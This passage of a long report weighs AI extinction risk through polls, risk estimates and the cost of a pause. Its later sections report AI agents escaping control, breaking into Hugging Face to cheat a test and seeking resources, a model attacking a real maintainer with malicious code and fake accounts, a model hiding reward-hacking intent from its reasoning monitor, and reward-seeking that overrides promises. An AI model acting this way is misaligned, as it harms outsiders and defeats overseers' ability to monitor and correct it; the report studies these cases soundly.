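| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

If extinction stories distracted people, the last three rows should contain negative numbers. Only one number there is negative, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third study did not reproduce this negative result, but it had no British participants, so it could not repeat the British half of the second study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

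*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from this study that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The first study fits that idea, because the extinction headlines also raised concern about immediate harm, but the later studies don't confirm it. The headlines probably had little effect on immediate concerns in either direction.

Participants read five headlines once, so the experiments can't show what years of coverage do. The control group read no news, so part of the effect could come from reading anything alarming about AI. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a legislature with time for one bill has to choose. The ratings don't measure whom people blame, which was a large part of Gebru and colleagues' objection. The study is good evidence that people can worry about bias and extinction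 at once, but it doesn't show whether politicians act on both.

### Longer arguments and different messages

An hour of argument can change minds too, at least among willing listeners. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares summarised the case he had made with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

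The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised theirs, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The largest shift was among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to give a higher number the second time. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask whether anyone now wanted a pause, so the survey is evidence about the audience's beliefs but not about the policies they wanted.

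Extinction may be a poor subject for persuading people to act. The Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants more public pressure for AI regulation, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

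The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Those explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them. The test only ranked messages against each other, so the extinction messages may still have moved some people. Choosing a compelling message is also much easier than writing to a politician. The foundation's researchers take extinction risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want this result, but it does support the campaign they propose.

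### American polls in autumn 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans repeatedly in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned. In the most recent poll, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

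On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Campaigners who talk mostly about loss of control are therefore describing the danger that fewer people put first.

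The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of this are sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But in a separate poll by Quinnipiac, only 24% said they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

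It is harder to say whether September's warnings changed anyone's mind. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% already thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found a lower share in September, but it used a different panel, so this doesn't show that the share fell, and there's no sign that it jumped either.

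Since 2023, opinion has divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity grew from 42% that year to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The amount of coverage is unlikely to explain this, because right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones, at least until late 2024. Conservatives may be following Donald Trump, who dismisses the risk, or liberals may distrust AI companies more, but the trend alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

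### How wording changes the answer

Polls taken less than a year apart can find very different levels of belief in AI extinction. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that when The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters the following summer, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The 26-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. The polls sampled different populations, but they also used different wording, and "destroy humanity" is broader than "go extinct" because it can also describe the ruin of a way of life.

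These answers are poor estimates of probability. Someone who thought extinction was almost certain would presumably treat little else as important. In 2023, YouGov found that 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause. Much of what pollsters record is probably general unease.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives on offer.

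| Poll | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, September 2026, 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks; or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | Four options on pace, including stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
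| Future of Life Institute (2025), October 2025, adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in support |

When people could choose a slowdown instead, fewer than a third wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported on 18 September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A campaigner who cites majority support for a pause and a company head who says that most people prefer pacing can therefore both be telling the truth. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, found more than twice as much support for a pause as Quinnipiac did. It also found that nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. If it put both proposals to the same people, at least a third must have supported both, even though only one would halt development.

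Other campaigners have used questions that are hard to answer with "no". In September 2025 the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. The progressive campaign group Demand Progress published the results in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which reported that 63% agreed. Almost any technology could be used dangerously, so agreeing reveals little about someone's view of AI. A campaigner's result may still be right. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. Quinnipiac, which is not a campaign group, found that 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent standards even if that slowed development.

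Mentioning China in a poll question matters less than stating the downside of going slowly. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). But Fox News did not tell them that careful development might mean losing to those countries.

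Public First did state that drawback in its question. *大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, says that 43% favored safety even if the United States fell behind other countries, while 37% preferred to take risks to stay in the lead. That margin is six points, compared with 17 points for a pause over continued development in the same sample. The two questions differ in other ways, but the comparison is the best indication of how much support for restraint depends on people believing it has no drawbacks.

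On the other hand, few Americans seem to see competition with China as the main purpose of AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

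People who want slower AI progress don't necessarily object to the technology itself. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked in July whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, 49.5% disagreed.

### Other countries

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Across the five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They worried more when AI affected something close to them, with 57% concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

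Europeans may be calmer than Americans about AI at work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a European Union survey in which more than 60% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. They note that European workers generally have stronger legal protection. But part of the contrast may come from the wording, because the two questions are so different.

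In a 2024 survey by the research company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population as a whole. People who like AI products can also want strict limits on superintelligence, so the figure is a weak guide to how Chinese people would see a pause.

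### How much people care

Few American voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct rank AI among their most important issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

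Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because those three may not be among a voter's top two issues either. As the headline suggests, the polling, by Blue Rose Research, links AI's importance to money and inequality. Similarly, in an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters said that AI hurts privacy and 56% said that it hurts American job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

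Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. That could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, compares AI to abortion before 2022, when polls gave little sign of how much the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans.

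People may also support restraint without having extinction in mind. The LessWrong post *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that some survey respondents who were unaware of the extinction risk supported far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

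Fear of extinction probably did not drive these votes. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opposition was also strong well before September's warnings. In a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

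The votes fit the Seismic Foundation's finding that people respond most to harms they can picture in their own lives, but they are less reliable evidence of whether people fear extinction. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised, so the towns don't represent the country. Even a voter terrified of superintelligence would have had little reason to mention it, because a company turned away by one town can build in another. None of the measures offered a pause in AI development, so the results don't show how many people would have voted for one.

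## Is the risk large enough to justify the cost of delay?

For people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point. That figure assumes AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If it would prevent fewer, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify the delay. The size of the risk is much harder to estimate. Published estimates run from less than 0.01% to more than 95%, and the incidents of 2026 support some steps in the argument for extinction better than others.

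### The argument and its critics

The argument that AI could escape control and kill everyone has four premises:

1. People will build AI that far exceeds human abilities.
2. Its aims may differ from what people want.
3. It could gain enough power to get its way even if people resisted.
4. People could not correct it in time.

Money could run out before the first of these premises comes true. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) thinks rising investment explains why AI progress looks exponential, and that a market panic could end it. But wolajacy accepts that chips would keep improving even then. The premise has no deadline, so a crash would postpone superhuman AI without ruling it out.

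Critics of the second premise doubt that an AI's aims would be wrong in a way that matters. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, wants to stop dangerous AI development but has listed many weaknesses in the usual argument that AI poses an extinction risk. In her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she pointed out that image generators learn to draw convincing human faces, although nobody could write down the rules for drawing one. An AI might learn human values in the same way, with errors small enough for people to live with. The usual reply is that a system can know what people value without caring about it.

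An AI could also be intelligent without being powerful. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees "no realistic path to AI killing us all" for at least three years. He thinks an AI would have to evade other AI systems monitoring it long enough to cause a disaster, for example with biological weapons. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. His objection is mostly about timing, and three years won't be enough if alignment takes longer. Monitoring also helps only if the monitoring systems don't share the fault of the AI they monitor.

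Critics of the fourth premise expect people to handle AI as they have handled other dangerous technologies. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, calls AI "roughly a normal science like physics or biology", though perhaps a more dangerous one. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, notes that people can still turn off today's systems once they find them, but also complains that OpenAI and Anthropic seem able to run AI on such a scale that they cannot see what it is doing. Engineers also could not learn from an accident that left no survivors.

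An argument with several uncertain steps is less likely to hold than any single step. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones held. Multiplying them (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Raising the two 40% steps to 70% would have made the original estimate about 16%.

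### What the incidents of 2026 add

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents had started breaking loose inside the company in May, two months before they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. We know a lot about their behaviour because they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and often spelled out their reasoning (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*).

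The other incident happened in July, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model's answers, when researchers questioned it separately, often described attacking as harmful.

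That result is a problem for the hope that AI will absorb human values from its training data, because the model could often recognise the harm but went ahead anyway.

However, both incidents began as hacking tests, so people had set the systems up to attack something. In the institute's test, they had also left internet access on and turned safeguards off. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post, mentions the milder interpretation that the behaviour is closer to an addiction than to a deep fault in the systems' aims. If so, developers might fix it by changing what they reward in training. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but their output also described it as a test more often, which may be why they attacked less.

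Some of the OpenAI agents sacrificed themselves for their group, which offers some support for Yann LeCun's view that AI need not have a drive to preserve itself. But the agents still sought internet access and other resources.

The incidents are good evidence for the second premise, that an AI's aims can differ from what people want. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could gain decisive power. The evidence on whether people can correct an AI is mixed, because people stopped the agents, but only after the agents had attacked outsiders.

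How far such incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for disaster than in a safe one. Suppose a person starts with a 10% chance of disaster, or odds of 1 to 9. If they think the incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for disaster, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If they think careless training would make the incidents equally likely in both worlds, their estimate should stay at 10%.

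### Where the probabilities come from

In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but some researchers gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 14.4%.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that produced lower figures. It brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well for geopolitical events. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament took place before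 GPT-4, so participants didn't know about the agents that have caused alarm this year.

Individuals have also published estimates. One of the more alarming came from Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 2026), he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

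| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | below 0.01% | Existential catastrophe, no date |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similar loss of power within 100 years |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
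| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Existential catastrophe, no date |
| Irving, 2026 | about 50% | Everyone dies, if developers create superintelligence |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote in 2023 that there was about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Irving's figure assumes that developers will build superintelligence, so anyone who doubts this would have to lower the figure to estimate the overall risk.

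The estimates aren't independent either. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. A reader who averages his figure with his colleagues' figures therefore counts the colleagues' views twice.

Few people explain how they reached their estimate of the risk. Yoshua Bengio did in 2023, when he put it at about 20%. He thought there was a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Both inputs are personal judgements, and so is LeCun's claim that an AI catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk from thousands of smaller impacts, but they have no comparable record for AI.

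### Can governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic that an estimate of AI extinction risk is sound. The first is to look at similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in history resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because the system is purely physical, but no such theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

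Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't justify trusting their estimates of very small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. A community of forecasters could therefore exaggerate the risk of extinction for decades without anyone being able to tell from their record.

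They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Governments should therefore choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They think restricting AI development fails this test and would probably increase the risk.

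A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This is a good reply, because a government that decides not to restrict AI is acting as if the risk is below some level, even if it never names a number. Letting development continue also exposes people to a danger they haven't agreed to, so opponents of restrictions arguably have to justify themselves too.

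The essay is still right that nobody should treat 3% and 0.38% as measurements. It is safer to ask how much risk a delay would need to remove to be worthwhile, and then whether a reduction that large is plausible. This also addresses another reader's point that a policymaker needs to know what a policy would change. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could still oppose a delay that would not lower it.

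### What a year's delay has to achieve

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day. If launching it now has an extinction risk of *p*, a person alive today survives with probability 1 − *p*. If launching it a year later has a lower risk of *q*, the same person survives with probability 0.9925 × (1 − *q*), because 0.75% of people die while they wait. Waiting is better when

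*p* − *q* > 0.0075 × (1 − *q*).

The delay has to cut extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points if the remaining risk *q* is small, but by only half as much if *q* is 50%, because launching early would then probably kill many of the people it was supposed to save.

Real medicine would be slower, because new treatments usually need trials and take time to reach most of the world. If AI prevented half of all deaths at first, and each person it saved lived ten more years, the average person would lose 0.0075 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.0375 years of life from a year's delay. In an extinction, they would lose about 40 years, Bostrom's round figure for how long the average person has left. A year's delay would therefore break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0375 ÷ 40, or about 0.09 percentage points.

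Counting future generations lowers it too, because extinction would prevent their lives, while a delay would only make them wait for the benefits. If we counted nine future people for each person alive today, extinction would be ten times as bad and the original 0.75 would fall to 0.075. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom took this reasoning much further and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. But if other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and AI would eliminate them, each year of delay would have to reduce AI risk by at least that much to make humanity safer.

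### How much is extra income worth?

AI might also make people much richer, and economists can compare that gain with the risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large a one-time extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

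Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. On that scale, a year of life at current income is worth 6. With γ at 2, doubling someone's income raises this to 6.5, and infinite income raises it only to 7.

The table gives the highest extinction risk that is acceptable in Jones's model. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

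| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives infinite income at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Income alone justifies a large gamble only if γ is close to 1. Jones finds it unappealing that a γ of 1 or less would justify almost any risk for infinite income, and many economists use higher values. Longer lives make much more difference than higher income because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which implies accepting less risk than the table suggests.

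In this model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. If AI brings infinite income but doesn't extend lives, and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer. But Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. After a one-year delay, nearly all of those future people would still get their longer lives, so this result is not an argument against waiting.

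Jones's scale can also show how much a year's delay would have to reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. With γ at 2, infinite income is worth one extra unit a year, which a year's delay would give up. A person with 40 years left would lose 40 × 7 = 280 units to extinction, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1/280, or 0.36 percentage points. With γ at 1, an immediate 55-fold rise in income would be worth four extra units a year and the loss from extinction would be 400 units, so the break-even cut would be 4/400, or one percentage point. Including the ordinary growth that would happen without AI, which these calculations ignore, would lower both figures.

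| What AI would do immediately | Cut in extinction risk needed from a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 0.75 percentage points |
| Prevent every death, counting nine future people for each person alive | 0.075 |
| Prevent half of deaths, adding ten years to each life saved | 0.09 |
| Double everyone's income (γ = 2) | 0.19 |
| Give everyone infinite income (γ = 2) | 0.36 |
| Multiply income by 55 (γ = 1) | 1 |

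If the risk is 10%, a delay that removed a thirteenth of it would pass every test here except the last. If the risk is 3%, the delay would have to remove about a quarter of it to pass the first test. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even a delay that removed all of the risk would fail the first test, but one that removed a quarter of it would pass the second and third. At LeCun's 0.01%, no delay could pass any of them. People may therefore agree completely about ethics and economics but disagree about pausing because they estimate the risk differently. They may also agree on the risk but disagree about whether a delay would reduce it, which depends on what safety researchers could do with an extra year.

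### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people who are already alive. If they have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If *p* is the risk of extinction, launching immediately gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

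The 97% figure can't settle whether to wait, because it comes from comparing going ahead with never going ahead. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. In his basic model, the best date is later if people discount the future or value their first extra decades more than their thousandth year.

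His model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that people face the same risk of death every year, so an average of 40 years left means that 1 in 40, or 2.5%, die each year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because most deaths come late in life. The difference matters a great deal for short delays. Suppose extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. With a death rate of 2.5%, even the first year of waiting would roughly break even. At 0.75%, it would be worth waiting ten years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 7%.

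Bostrom's preferred plan is a later version of the "surgical pause". Developers would move quickly until they could build a superintelligence and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) objects that the incentive to continue would be strongest at that point, when AI could do most jobs and make its owners enormous profits. Like Mowshowitz, he expects AI that can help with safety research to speed up capability research too, perhaps even more. He admits that mass unemployment might make a late pause more popular, but thinks that is a poor reason to wait.

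The best date also depends on who is choosing. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than healthy, comfortable people do, and Jones finds the same for people on low incomes. But these comparisons leave out future generations, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom stresses that a final judgement would have to consider other factors.

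### Would a pause ever end?

All of these calculations assume that a one-year delay lasts one year. wolajacy expects a pause to cause an "AI winter", a long period in which investors give up on the technology. Once funding stopped growing, the process would be difficult to restart. wolajacy argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, because everyone now alive would eventually die without it.

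Grace (2026) disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me*, seeing little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She compares this fear to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say, and that regulating it too little is far more dangerous than regulating it too much.

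Her reply is convincing against the fear of a permanent halt, but less so against the fear of a halt lasting several decades. American utilities started building almost no new nuclear reactors for about thirty years from the late 1970s, although the technology worked and no national law banned it. AI companies are in a stronger position because they could keep selling their existing models during a pause in training, and those models already bring in billions of dollars.

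More than a fifth of the people alive today would die during a thirty-year halt. If a planned one-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting that long, the share of people expected to die during it would rise from 0.75% to about 2.7% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 20). But the longer halt would also give researchers more time to reduce the risk. For someone who counts future generations equally, thirty years matter very little, and Grace's comparison with a person on fire seems about right. Someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to ask how a pause would end before supporting it.

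Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company that pauses alone should resume training if others don't follow its example. A worldwide pause would need a different rule for when to resume, because governments would have to agree on when AI was safe enough to continue, or on how much risk to accept.

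## Would extra time make AI safer?

Extra time makes AI safer if safety research gains on AI's capabilities. Two experiments, from 2025 and 2026, suggest that researchers could use a pause well, because they can still learn a lot from existing models about how training goes wrong. Neither experiment produced a fix, so it's unclear whether a year or two would be enough. A pause could even do harm if safety researchers need new models to study, or if companies train a far stronger model as soon as it ends.

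### When a pause helps

Suppose that researchers need four more years, at their usual speed, to learn how to control some dangerous kind of AI, and that developers will build it in two. Safety research will be two years late. An ordinary year doesn't change this, because both groups get a year closer to their goals. During a pause, the shortfall shrinks by

length of the pause × (speed of safety research − speed of capability research),

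where each speed is a share of the normal one. If a pause lasts two years, with safety research at full speed and capability research at a third of its normal speed, the shortfall shrinks by 16 months and eight remain. If safety research also drops to half speed, the pause removes only four months. If it drops below a third, the pause makes the problem worse.

Companies could also speed up safety research by moving people and chips to it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026. The company linked the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. It called the count a rough proxy, but the increase suggests that a company can do much more safety work without an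 industry-wide pause.

It's hard to speed up safety research without also speeding up capabilities research. In 2017, a group that included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano published a way to train AI on human preferences, partly as safety work. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. A pause that exempted all safety research would have allowed that work to continue.

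### What existing models can teach

Amodei thinks a slowdown would be worthwhile now because current models, unlike those of 2023, can misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described one example in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). A model they were training on programming tasks sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and its written reasoning often stated the plan. When the researchers penalised it for such reasoning, it continued to cheat but learned to hide its intent, so anyone monitoring only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

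The other example comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model does what its user or developer wants, or whatever it has learned will be rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers. They call the second tendency reward-seeking. In one test, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 when a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

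Hints like that are unreliable as a measurement, because a model may treat them as part of a test. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned. They trained two copies of it on fake news articles, academic papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

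grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops.

For example, if the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at several stages of one training run for OpenAI's o3 model, using versions without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. The model's honesty also came to depend on the grader. In one scenario, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. At the late stage, whether it kept its promise depended far more on which behaviour it had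 learned the grader rewards.

The researchers also checked their method on a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had deliberately trained to cheat. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests using the same technique to study other tendencies that a model might hide if it detected a test.

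The study supports Amodei's argument in a way he doesn't mention. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so researchers were still learning something important from a model more than a year old. A ban on training more capable models would not have stopped them, as long as it let them retrain existing ones.

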